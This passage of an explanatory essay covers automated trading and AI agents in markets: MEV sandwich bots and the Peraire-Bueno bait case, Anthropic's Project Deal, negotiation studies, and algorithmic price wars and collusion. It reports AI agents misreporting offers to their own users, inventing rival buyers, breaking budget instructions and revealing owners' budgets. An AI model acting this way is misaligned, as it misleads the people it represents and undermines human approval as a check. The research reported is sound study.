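Better evidence comes from brokers, who know when a client is selling a lot. *Brokers and Order Flow Leakage* (Barbon et al., 2019) examined large forced sales of US shares and found that the brokers' other clients were more likely to sell alongside the distressed fund than to buy from it. This raised the fund's cost of selling by about 40%. The study covered investment firms in general, so it doesn't show how much of this selling came from programs. But a program that sells a fixed share of trading volume every minute, as Waddell & Reed's did, could be easy for other programs to recognize.

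### Sandwich trades

On a public blockchain, a predatory program can see what others are about to do. Ethereum is a shared record of transactions that thousands of computers maintain. It groups transactions into blocks, about one every 12 seconds, and a transaction sent in the usual way is visible to everyone while it waits. Transactions in a block don't have to run in the order they arrived, so a program can pay to have its own go first.

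*Flash Boys 2.0*, by Daian and colleagues (2019), documented programs that did this. These bots watched for profitable trades on exchanges that run on Ethereum, then bid against one another in transaction fees for a place ahead of them. The researchers introduced the term "miner extractable value", or MEV, for the profit available to whoever controls the order of transactions. (Ethereum no longer has miners, and the M now usually stands for "maximal".)

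A sandwich trade is one way to extract this value. A bot finds a customer's pending purchase, buys the same asset just before it and sells just after it. Many of these exchanges hold a pool of two assets and set the price by a formula, commonly that the two quantities multiplied together must stay constant. Suppose a pool holds 1 million dollars and 1 million tokens, and a customer wants to spend $50,000 on tokens. Without a bot, the customer gets 47,619 tokens. With one, and ignoring fees, this happens:

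| Step | Dollars in pool | Tokens in pool |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Bot pays $50,000 for 47,619 tokens | 1,050,000 | 952,381 |
| Customer pays $50,000 for 43,290 tokens | 1,100,000 | 909,091 |
| Bot sells 47,619 tokens for $54,751 | 1,045,249 | 956,710 |

The bot makes $4,751 and the customer gets 4,329 fewer tokens. The bot takes very little risk if it can arrange for all three transactions to go through together or not at all.

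Customers can reduce their losses by setting a minimum number of tokens they will accept. In this example, if the customer will accept at most 1% fewer tokens than expected, the bot can spend only about $5,161 on its first purchase, and its profit drops to about $525. A higher minimum protects the customer better but makes the purchase more likely to fail if the price moves for ordinary reasons.

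Flashbots, a company that builds software for this kind of trading, counted more than $600 million of extracted value on Ethereum between January 2020 and September 2022. Most of it came from closing price gaps between exchanges, not from sandwiches, and the count is too old to indicate what bots extract today. The bots also don't keep all they extract. When several find the same opportunity, they bid up the fee for going first, much as traders in the race for speed spend money on cables, and much of the profit goes to whoever assembles the block.

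### The brothers who baited the bots

A bot that reliably buys ahead of large orders is easy to exploit. In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million in about 12 seconds from sandwich bots, which trade this way. They had spent months preparing and studied how the bots traded, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*.

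The brothers placed eight bait transactions that looked like purchases worth sandwiching. After the bots bought first, the brothers replaced their own purchases with sales. Suppose, for example, that a pool holds $100 and 100 tokens, and a bot pays $900 for 90 of the tokens because it expects a large purchase to follow. The pool now holds $1,000 and 10 tokens. If the brothers then sell 90 tokens of their own into the pool, they collect $900, and the bot can sell its 90 tokens for only about $47.

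*The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that prosecutors at the trial presented a case in which a bot had swapped $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25.

The bots' owners had a safeguard against this kind of switch. Most validators, the computers that propose new blocks, use MEV-Boost, a program that lets specialist firms decide the order of transactions. A go-between called a relay keeps a block's contents hidden until the validator has signed a summary of it. The brothers' validator signed a summary in which two important fields were set to zero. The relay released the contents without checking these fields, so the brothers could see the bots' trades and rearrange them.

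Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. The jury couldn't agree on a verdict, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025. She acquitted them of all charges on 16 November 2026, and there will be no second trial.

Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the person or system receiving it. Clarke found that the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay never looked at them. She also found no false statements in the transactions themselves, which she wrote "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*.

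The ruling doesn't make such schemes legal in general. Clarke said the court wasn't deciding whether the brothers had acted morally or had committed some other crime. But the ruling does show how much legality depends on a market's rules. Sarao's orders and the brothers' bait both prompted other programs to react to trades that would never happen as shown. Sarao did this on a futures exchange covered by a ban on spoofing, while Ethereum had, in Clarke's words, "no terms of use".

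The bots' owners were also unsympathetic victims, since they were trying to profit from the orders that trapped them. Fortune (2024) notes that many people in the cryptocurrency business find this sort of trading distasteful, although it isn't illegal.

### What investors gained from automated trading

Despite these losses, there is good evidence that automation made trading cheaper. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) studied a change in 2003, when the New York Stock Exchange began to publish its best quotes automatically, which made it easier for programs to trade. The exchange introduced the change for a few stocks at a time, so the study could compare stocks that had switched with those that had not yet switched. Automated trading increased after the switch, and spreads narrowed for large companies, but the study found no clear benefit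 for small ones.

Programs can offer better prices than human dealers partly because they update their quotes faster and so are less likely to trade at an old price. The fastest firms in London also posted many of the quotes that investors relied on. Two of the six firms that won most races supplied 31% of the quotes hit in those races, so driving fast firms out of the market could easily make trading more expensive.

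Sniping costs a household very little. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost at about 0.0053% of the value of trades outside races. On a £10,000 purchase, that is 53p out of a total spread cost of a little over £3. They conclude that ordinary savers needn't worry about it when planning for retirement. A pension fund that trades £10 billion of shares a year would pay about £530,000, at its members' expense.

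Investors are therefore probably much better off than when people traded by shouting on exchange floors, but this doesn't justify the race. Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. They estimate that trading would cost 17% less without races, assuming that the programs still post quotes and look for price gaps. On this estimate, investors could keep the benefits of automation without paying for the race.

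Spoofing and sandwich trades are harder to defend than closing price gaps between exchanges, which at least helps customers find similar prices everywhere. A sandwich bot only makes the customer pay more for a purchase that would have gone through anyway.

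## How well do AI agents trade for the people they represent?

Economists hope that AI agents will make ordinary purchases cheaper, as automation did for share trading. Much of what buyers spend on an ordinary purchase is their own time.

### Why agents could make trade cheaper

Besides paying the price, a buyer has to find sellers, compare them, haggle, agree on terms and check that the seller keeps to them. Economists call the costs of this work transaction costs. In 1937, Ronald Coase argued that these costs help determine what firms do for themselves and what they buy from others. In *The Coasean Singularity* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that AI agents could do much of this work at very low cost.

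Suppose sellers of a used bike ask anything from $100 to $200, with every price equally common. Getting a quote takes a shopper 20 minutes, which the shopper values at $10. The lowest of n quotes averages 100 + 100/(n + 1) dollars. A second quote saves $16.67 on average, but a third saves only $8.33, so the shopper stops at two and expects to pay $133 for the bike. An agent that can get quotes for 10 cents each should collect 31 of them and expect to pay $103.

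Agents may also bargain for longer than people, who often settle because haggling takes up their time. An agent can negotiate with many sellers at once and for months. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027. They think agents could do the most to cut excess profits where firms exploit customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't match their usage.

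They also expect problems, such as congestion. In the bike example, sellers used to get two inquiries per sale and now get 31. This does little harm if software answers them, but an employer whose staff must read about 15 times as many job applications may find it harder to pick the right person. Another problem is price obfuscation, in which sellers make their prices harder to compare, for example by moving part of the price into fees. The internet mostly didn't eliminate price differences between shops, although many economists once predicted it would.

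It is also unclear who would keep the savings. A seller that learns how much a customer is willing to pay can offer a more suitable product, but it can also raise the price. Shahidi and colleagues consider the overall effect on welfare an empirical question.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how AI agents trade real goods for real people. In December 2025, 69 employees in its San Francisco office each received a $100 budget. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Humans could not step in, and the agents did not need their approval for anything.

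Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants didn't learn which one until they had answered a survey about the results. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and participants then met to exchange the goods.

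The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
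| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with deals (1 to 7) | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The price effects compare sales of the same item in different markets. They are about 12% or 13% of the mean price of $20.05, which is a fairer comparison for an average effect than the median price of $12, relative to which they are large. Some gaps were much wider. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while a Haiku agent got $35 for the same stone. Anthropic cautions that the estimates may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

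A higher price moves money from the buyer to the seller and creates no new value. If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, their advantages nearly cancel, and the price rises by only about 23 cents. The price advantage therefore depends on having a better agent than the other side, and mostly disappears once everyone uses Opus. Opus users' two extra deals per person could be a real gain, but some may have come at the expense of Haiku users who wanted the same items.

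Participants hardly seemed to notice the difference. They rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This split is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference, because in a group this small, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for statistical significance.

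Telling an agent to be aggressive had no detectable effect on prices. Sellers who asked for tough bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the remaining difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for tough bargaining didn't pay less either. The agents did follow instructions about style, and one negotiated throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its owner's request.

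Project Deal shows that agents can run a small, friendly market. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, the items were cheap, all the agents used one developer's models, and nobody was trying to cheat. The gap between strong and weak agents could be wider among strangers and firms with more at stake, and new kinds of failure could appear.

### What agents don't know about their owners

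One agent in Project Deal bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had, because it had guessed his taste correctly but didn't know what he owned.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each person also ranked ten books, so the researchers could check how well the agent understood their taste. When comparing two of these books, the agent and its owner agreed on which was better 61% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

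Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The market still fell short of the best possible result, mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented and less because of how they traded. The researchers reran each market dozens of times and found that, as in Project Deal, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

If missing information is the main problem, selling should be easier to delegate than buying. Shahidi and colleagues point out that someone selling a house mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the layout.

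### Searching a larger market

In Microsoft's simulated market, researchers can change how many sellers an agent sees and calculate the best result it could have achieved. A purchase counts as a success only if the restaurant provides every dish and every amenity that the customer asked for. The customer's gain is

gain = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price of the requested dishes. For dishes that cost $15 on average, a customer who pays $14 for the right meal gains $16. One who pays $12 at a restaurant without the requested parking loses $12.

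The near-perfect results came from an ideal search, which gave each customer's agent the three best matches. In a more realistic version, agents wrote their own search queries and received pages of ten restaurants, matched only by menu. The stronger models still did better than always buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, because they could ask about amenities. However, they didn't do better than choosing at random among the restaurants that met every requirement.

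Agents did worse for their customers when they had more options. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason as little as possible) and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. In the bike example, by contrast, more quotes always help. Most models contacted only a few of the restaurants they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but didn't do better. Microsoft's researchers suspect that with a long list, agents talk to more unsuitable restaurants, receive poor offers early and accept them.

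The size of these declines depends on the scoring. If 100 customers would each gain $15 from the right meal, and 20 of them instead waste $15 on the wrong one, the total gain falls by 40%. If the right meal were worth three times its average price instead of twice, the same 20 mistakes would reduce the total by only 30%. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) warns more generally that results from simulated markets can mislead. In its case study, a safety rule appeared to work well, but the result depended largely on the software built around the agents. The direction of Microsoft's results is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

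### Why fast sellers could beat good ones

Microsoft also tested whether the order in which offers arrive affects which one an agent accepts. Depending on the model and the type of business, agents chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. The researchers describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. The effect was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

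Taking the first offer is costly only when offers differ. In the bike example, the first quote averages $150, while the best of three averages $125.

Agents' habit of taking the first offer could start a speed race among sellers. Suppose two restaurants serve the same meal to 100 customers, whose agents take the first offer 80% of the time and the cheaper one otherwise. Restaurant A replies in one second and charges $14. Restaurant B replies in two seconds and charges $12. A gets 80 orders and B gets 20. B gains nothing by cutting its price further, because it already wins every customer whose agent compares prices. If it replies faster than A, it gets all 100. A then needs an even faster system, and the two become like the trading firms that kept paying for quicker links. Both restaurants also have a reason to send an offer before checking that they can provide what the customer wants.

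Speed is an advantage here because the buying agents don't wait to compare offers, whereas on a stock exchange the advantage comes from the market's design. The buying agents' developers could therefore remove it by making the agents wait a minute and compare offers. The models Microsoft tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may already wait longer.

### Bargaining between unequal agents

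In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents negotiate the prices of real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also had a budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost.

The researchers first used a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, as both buyer and seller, then replaced one of them with a weaker model. Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more, and weaker sellers received about 7% to 14% less. These are percentages of the price, so the effect on profit could be much larger. A shop that pays $70 for an item and sells it for $86 instead of $100 loses almost half its profit.

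Some agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, went over its budget in about 12% of cases, compared with less than 3% for OpenAI's o3. Some sellers' agents accepted less than the item had cost the seller. Other agents kept haggling until the 30-round limit, even after the seller had named its lowest price.

Agents bargained less when they had larger budgets, and some paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller asked for the buyer's budget and the agent revealed it, despite instructions to avoid doing so. A payment limit that the agent can't override would stop it from exceeding its budget, but not from paying too much within that budget.

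These models are all old now, but newer work suggests that the problem persists in better ones. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found similar exploitative patterns in the frontier models of the time. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues told agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this accurately but didn't reliably get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the outcome.

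AI agents usually reach a deal, but they can lose much of its value by taking too long. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains. But they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for a theoretically rational bargainer. After subtracting losses from delay, they captured only 66.2% of the gains, compared with 96.4% for the rational bargainer. In practice, an extra round may hardly matter if agents exchange offers in seconds, but it may matter a lot if a factory is waiting for parts.

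### What happens when the user takes part

Agents might do better if people stayed involved. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, using 11,200 negotiations with eight models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In some negotiations, one side's agent had a user, played by another AI model, whom it could consult and whose approval it needed for the final deal.

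A side's payout was 13.7% higher on average when it had a user. A user who only sent stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you" didn't raise the payout, and one who gave real answers only at the start raised it by 7%. These results don't necessarily conflict with Project Deal, because answering an agent's questions gives it more information than telling it to be tough.

The largest gains came in simple games about a price or a sum of money, where one side's gain is the other's loss. There was no significant gain in two games where both sides could benefit by swapping items they valued differently. The users therefore seem to have helped their agents take a larger share more than they helped them find better deals for both sides.

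Agents with a user also committed roughly twice as much misconduct toward the other side. For example, one threatened to go to other buyers when there were none. In 14.3% of games, agents misled or pressured their own users, as when one reported an offer of $52 that was really $48. An AI model identified these cases, so the rates are approximate. The misconduct was unrelated to payouts, so nobody could detect it from the results. Users who see only their agent's report may also approve a deal based on false information, which weakens human approval as a safeguard.

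### Exploitation or unequal skill?

When an Opus agent sells a ruby for $65 and a Haiku agent would have sold it for $35, the higher price is hard to call exploitation, because nobody lied and the buyer's agent was free to refuse. People with a good lawyer or a talent for haggling have always had a similar advantage.

By contrast, the seller's agents that asked for a buyer's budget and then charged more than the retail price preyed on the other agent's error. The agent that invented rival buyers attempted fraud. A customer could lose the same few dollars in each of these cases without noticing, so whether a gain is exploitative depends on how the agent obtained it.

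But it still matters whether people notice, because someone who can't tell that their agent pays 12% too much has no reason to switch, and its developer has less reason to improve it. This is Akerlof's used-car problem again, except that the agent is now the product whose quality is hidden. Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for reliable information about agents' performance, along with justified worries that developers will game the tests.

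A person who loses out in a trade may also have a complaint against their own agent. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests personal agents on privacy and consent as well as on how they bargain for their users. An agent that reveals its user's budget against instructions has failed to protect the user's privacy, even if the seller never uses the information and the price is good.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether inequality between agents is worse than existing inequalities, and argues that agents could reduce online platforms' power over users. Project Deal's results don't answer the question about inequality, because it had no group of people who traded for themselves. Haiku users did worse than Opus users, but they may still have done better than they would have without an agent, especially if they dislike haggling or would never have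 listed their things for sale.

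## When do automated sellers push prices out of control?

Most online shops post a price that buyers can accept or reject but not negotiate, and a program may change it many times a day in response to rivals' prices. Two such programs can drive prices absurdly high, or push them below what the sellers need to stay in business.

### A $23.7 million book about flies

In April 2011, a researcher in a biology lab went on Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic from 1992. Two sellers offered new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91, while fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54.

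The head of the laboratory, Michael Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, explains how this happened. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684.

A book that starts at $100 costs 100 × 1.2684ⁿ dollars after n rounds. It passes $23 million after 52 rounds, or less than two months at one round a day. The real price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, still 1.2706 times as much.

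Each rule made some sense alone. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and hoped its better ratings would attract a buyer, so it needed a markup to cover buying a copy elsewhere. But prices climb forever if the product of the two multipliers is more than 1, and against profnath's 0.9983, any markup above about 0.17% would have been enough. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the climb, much as a minimum price could have limited the big sale of 2010. The episode did little damage, because anyone who wanted the book could buy a used copy.

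A language model can take part in a similar price rise. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), a language model competed with a simple program that raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after a period without a sale. From the third period on, the model matched the program's price. The two sellers then split the customers, so the program kept making sales and raising its price, and the model followed. In period 21 they reached the highest price allowed, and they stayed there. This was a single run, but it shows that prices can climb even when neither seller sets its price as a markup on the other's.

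### Price wars that start over

Pricing programs more often undercut one another. Researchers at IBM studied this from the late 1990s, when price-comparison sites were new. *Dynamic pricing by software agents* (Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, 2000) simulates five sellers of the same product, which costs nothing to make. The most each buyer will pay is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A quarter of buyers check one seller's price, a quarter check two, and half check all five. A seller without competitors would charge 0.5, a price that half of the buyers would accept.

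Each seller's program picks the price that will earn the most until a rival next changes its price. At first this means going slightly below the cheapest rival, so prices fall until they reach about 0.0196. The cheapest seller gets 65% of buyers: the half who check every seller, 10% from those who check two and 5% from those who check one. The most expensive seller gets only the 5% who check no other seller. At a price of 0.5, half of these buy, so that seller's profit per buyer in the market is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125. A seller that undercuts everyone at price p earns 0.65 × p × (1 − p), which falls to 0.0125 when p is about 0.0196. Below that point, a seller earns more by raising its price to 0.5. The others then move to just under 0.5, and the undercutting starts again.

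Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle, after a conjecture published in 1925. *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles* (2021) quotes Maskin and Tirole's 1988 description, in which firms undercut each other until the price war becomes too costly and one of them raises its price.

Kephart and Greenwald (1999), in *Shopbot Economics*, found that the cycle arises when some buyers, but not all, check only one seller's price. Undercutting would win no customers if every buyer did this, and a seller that raised its price to 0.5 would have no customers if none did. Kephart and Brooks, in *Pricing information bundles in a dynamic environment*, found large price wars among sellers whose buyers were sensitive to price, but a stable price where buyers were sensitive to quality.

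These wars are less of a bargain than they sound. The product costs nothing to make in IBM's simulation, so the sellers' profit is also what buyers spend:

| Rule that all five sellers follow | Average profit per seller |
|---|---|
| Pick a random price, as game theory recommends when nobody can see rivals' prices | 0.0129 |
| Pick the best price until a rival moves (price war) | 0.0337 |
| Keep moving the price in one direction until profit drops, then reverse | 0.0387 |
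| Charge 0.5, as a cartel would | 0.0500 |

Sellers in an endless price war still earn about two thirds of what a cartel would, because prices stay well above the floor for much of each cycle. They would earn more if they all used the trial-and-error rule in the third row, which ignores rivals. But a lone undercutter among four such sellers earns 0.0690, while each of them earns 0.0225. Kephart and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma.

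### What foresight does to a price war

None of the sellers in these price wars considers how its rivals will respond. *Foresight-based pricing algorithms in an economy of software agents* (1998) found that even the smallest amount of foresight greatly reduced or ended price wars.

Programs can also learn from experience to plan ahead. Kephart and colleagues used Q-learning, in which a program estimates the total future profit from each possible price, giving less weight to later profits. Against one shortsighted rival, the learner undercut as usual until the rival's price fell to 0.196, then cut its own price to 0.037. The rival responded by raising its price to 0.5, and the learner settled just below that. Skipping the cheapest part of the cycle raised the learner's profit from 0.0892 to 0.1089 and its rival's to 0.1076.

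When both sellers learned and gave enough weight to the future, prices never fell below 0.44. Together they earned 0.2425, or 97% of the most that any two sellers could earn in this market. This foresight ends the price war at the buyers' expense, and the result is hard to tell apart from a cartel.

*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of e-commerce data, found that sellers cut their prices by 16.93% when they started to use automatic repricing, and that market prices fell by 9.67%. The companies that sell these tools then developed "resetting" rules, which regularly raise a seller's price. They hoped that competitors would follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, they did, and market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. Such cycles were relatively rare in the data.

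### Five firms and a year to survive

Sellers in IBM's basic simulation have no costs, so they cannot go bankrupt. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) adds costs in an experiment called "The Crash". Five firms, each run by a language model, sell the same product for 365 simulated days. Each firm starts with $500 and pays $1 per unit, $2 a day in overhead and a daily tax of 5% of its cash. Every day it sees some of its rivals' latest prices and its own results from the last few days, then sets a price and buys stock. About 30 buyers arrive each day. Each compares one, three or five firms and buys from the cheapest. A firm that runs out of cash leaves the market permanently.

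A firm must charge well over $1 to survive. If the five firms share the buyers evenly, each sells six units a day and needs about $1.33 per unit to cover its overhead. A firm that sells at exactly $1 goes bankrupt on day 51, mostly because of the tax.

With buyers who compared three firms, the outcome depended heavily on the model:

| Model running all five firms | Share of firms bankrupt | Final average price, relative to unit cost |
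|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.87 | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.67 | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | 1.94 |

The firms run by Gemini kept undercutting one another, even below unit cost, until most had failed, and then the survivor raised its price. The firms run by Claude settled at a price that kept all of them in business.

The researchers ran each condition only three times, with different random seeds, so each rate is based on 15 firms. Thirteen of Gemini's failed, so at least one of its three runs ended with no sellers. Firms in the same run affect one another, so 15 firms provide much less evidence than 15 separate experiments would. The gap between Gemini and GPT could easily be chance, though Gemini's gap with Claude is too wide to dismiss.

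Karten and colleagues then replaced some or all of the firms with "stabilizing firms", which used the same model but were instructed to keep their price above cost, including overhead, and not to follow competitors' price cuts. They also reviewed their own best past days before each decision. When buyers checked only one firm, having three stabilizing firms out of five lowered bankruptcy rates to between 0.13 and 0.20 for all three models. When buyers compared three firms, Gemini's rate was still above 0.80 with three stabilizing firms and fell to 0.07 only when all five were stabilizing. GPT's rate was also above 0.80 with three stabilizing firms, higher than its 0.67 with none, which is another sign that results from three runs are noisy.

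### Why more comparison led to more failures

When buyers compared all five firms, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even when all five were stabilizing. This seems odd at first, because a firm that obeys an instruction to price above cost can't lose money on a sale.

The instruction protects firms from bad sales, but they can still lose money by selling nothing. If every buyer sees every price, they all go to the cheapest firm, and a firm that charges one cent more has no customers. It still has to pay overhead and tax, so it lasts about 51 days without income, or less if it has bought stock it can't sell.

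Shopping agents could make this more common. If every buyer's agent collects 31 quotes, as in the bike example, tiny price differences can decide which sellers survive. IBM's results also suggest this, because a seller with a high price needs some customers who don't check other sellers.

Other experiments suggest that prices set by language-model sellers don't always crash. Bichler and colleagues also tested pairs of agents selling identical goods, a market where most older pricing algorithms end up charging close to cost. Agents that set a price every period, after seeing the full record of their rival's prices, kept prices high. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results, and revised their pricing every 25 periods, lowered their prices toward cost. In related tests, the information an agent received mattered more than whether it chose a single price or assigned probabilities to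 a range of prices.

The firms in "The Crash" could see rivals' prices and their own unsummarized results. In Bichler and colleagues' tests, having that information was associated with high prices, so some other feature of "The Crash" must explain the failures. It had five sellers instead of two, and they remembered only three days and had to pay costs even when they sold nothing. The heavy tax on cash probably mattered too, because it kept firms from saving enough to outlast a price war.

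Karten and colleagues liken the result to the 2010 Flash Crash. Share buyers returned within minutes of that crash, but a bankrupt firm in the simulation never returns and no new firm replaces it.

### When undercutting harms buyers

Buyers aren't necessarily worse off when firms go bankrupt. If three of the five firms closed and the other two kept competing, the price could fall because there would be less overhead to cover. At 30 sales a day, overhead adds 33 cents to each sale with five firms and 13 cents with two.

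Undercutting becomes harmful when sellers lose money on each sale, enough of them leave, and a survivor can then charge a monopoly price without attracting new competition. Suppose the normal price in a market like "The Crash" is $1.50 and a price war holds it at $0.90 for 50 days. The 30 daily buyers each save 60 cents a day, or $900 in total over the war. The one remaining firm then charges $3.42. If all 30 buyers keep buying, together they pay $57.60 a day more than before the war, which wipes out their savings in 16 days. If a new seller brings the price back to $1.50 after ten days, buyers still come out ahead.

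The harm therefore depends largely on how easily new sellers can enter. An online bookseller who charges too much may face a new rival the same afternoon, but building a rival to a delivery network could take years. "The Crash" allows no entry, so it shows something close to the worst case for buyers.

Reduced choice can also hurt buyers, even when prices are low. In another IBM simulation, three sellers of news articles chose both their prices and their subjects. They repeatedly abandoned less popular subjects to compete for the most profitable ones. Kephart and colleagues found that this often made readers as a group worse off, although the popular articles became cheaper.

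Undercutting is ordinary competition if prices stay above cost and sellers remain in business. The 9.67% fall in market prices after sellers adopted repricing tools is probably an example. Sellers may also call this a price war, and buyers can end up paying more if sellers follow advice to avoid one. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), 966 people designed pricing rules that competed in pairs for 50 periods at a time. Prices could range from 2 to 10 and the product cost nothing to make, so no price cut could cause a loss.

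Without advice, the average market price was 3.43. A short warning about price wars raised it by 0.70, or about 20%. When the screen also offered a one-click rule that started at 10 and then copied the rival's moves, the price was 1.85, or 54%, higher than without advice. The number of units sold never changed, so buyers paid the full increase.

Hillenbrand and colleagues also let language models design the rules. Llama 3.3, an older model, often undercut its rival and produced lower prices than people did. Models that reasoned at length before answering mostly chose to start at a high price and then copy their rival. When two such models met in mixed pairings, the average price was 5.20. These results suggest that more capable sellers could be less prone to ruinous price wars but still charge buyers more.

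The same problem affects the stabilizing firms. An instruction not to follow competitors' prices down can save a market in which everyone is selling at a loss, but it also discourages ordinary price cuts. In the stable runs of "The Crash", prices were between 1.45 and 2.69 times unit cost, while five equal firms needed only 1.33 times unit cost to cover their overhead. A narrower instruction that forbids selling at a loss but otherwise lets firms undercut each other freely would leave buyers more of the benefit of competition. It would not save a firm that has no customers, but perhaps such a firm should fail if the market has room for only two or three sellers.

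## When do selling agents collude instead of competing?

The price wars in IBM's simulations faded once the sellers' programs learned to plan ahead, although the programs couldn't exchange messages and nobody had told them to cooperate. Economists have argued ever since about whether such programs collude or just fail to discover that a lower price would earn them more.

### How a learning program finds a high price

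Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello gave the standard demonstration of collusion between pricing algorithms in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to supply, and in each period they simultaneously choose one of 15 prices. Under ordinary competition, each would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 from each.

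Each firm uses Q-learning, the method that IBM's learners used. The program keeps a table with an estimate, Q(s, p), of the total future profit from charging price p in situation s. The situation is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After charging p and earning profit π, the program changes a single entry:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × best Q(s′)]

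The new situation is s′, and best Q(s′) is the highest estimate in it. The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor, here 0.95.

Suppose both firms have been charging about 1.77, α is 0.15, and one program's estimate for cutting its price to 1.60 is 6.40. It tries the cut and earns 0.351. Its rival is likely to respond with a low price, so the best estimate in the new situation is only 6.20. The estimate for the cut becomes 0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × (0.351 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.38, which is slightly lower than before.

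The programs picked prices mostly at random at first and experimented less over time. They typically needed several hundred thousand periods to settle, or over a thousand years at one price a day.

The researchers measured the outcome by the profit gain, which is 0 if the firms earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

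It was usually between 70% and 90%. It was 85% in the main case, so each firm earned about 0.320. It fell to 64% with three firms and to 56% with four.

High profits alone don't prove collusion, so the researchers also forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in the next period. Both then raised their prices gradually and returned to near the old level after about five to seven periods.

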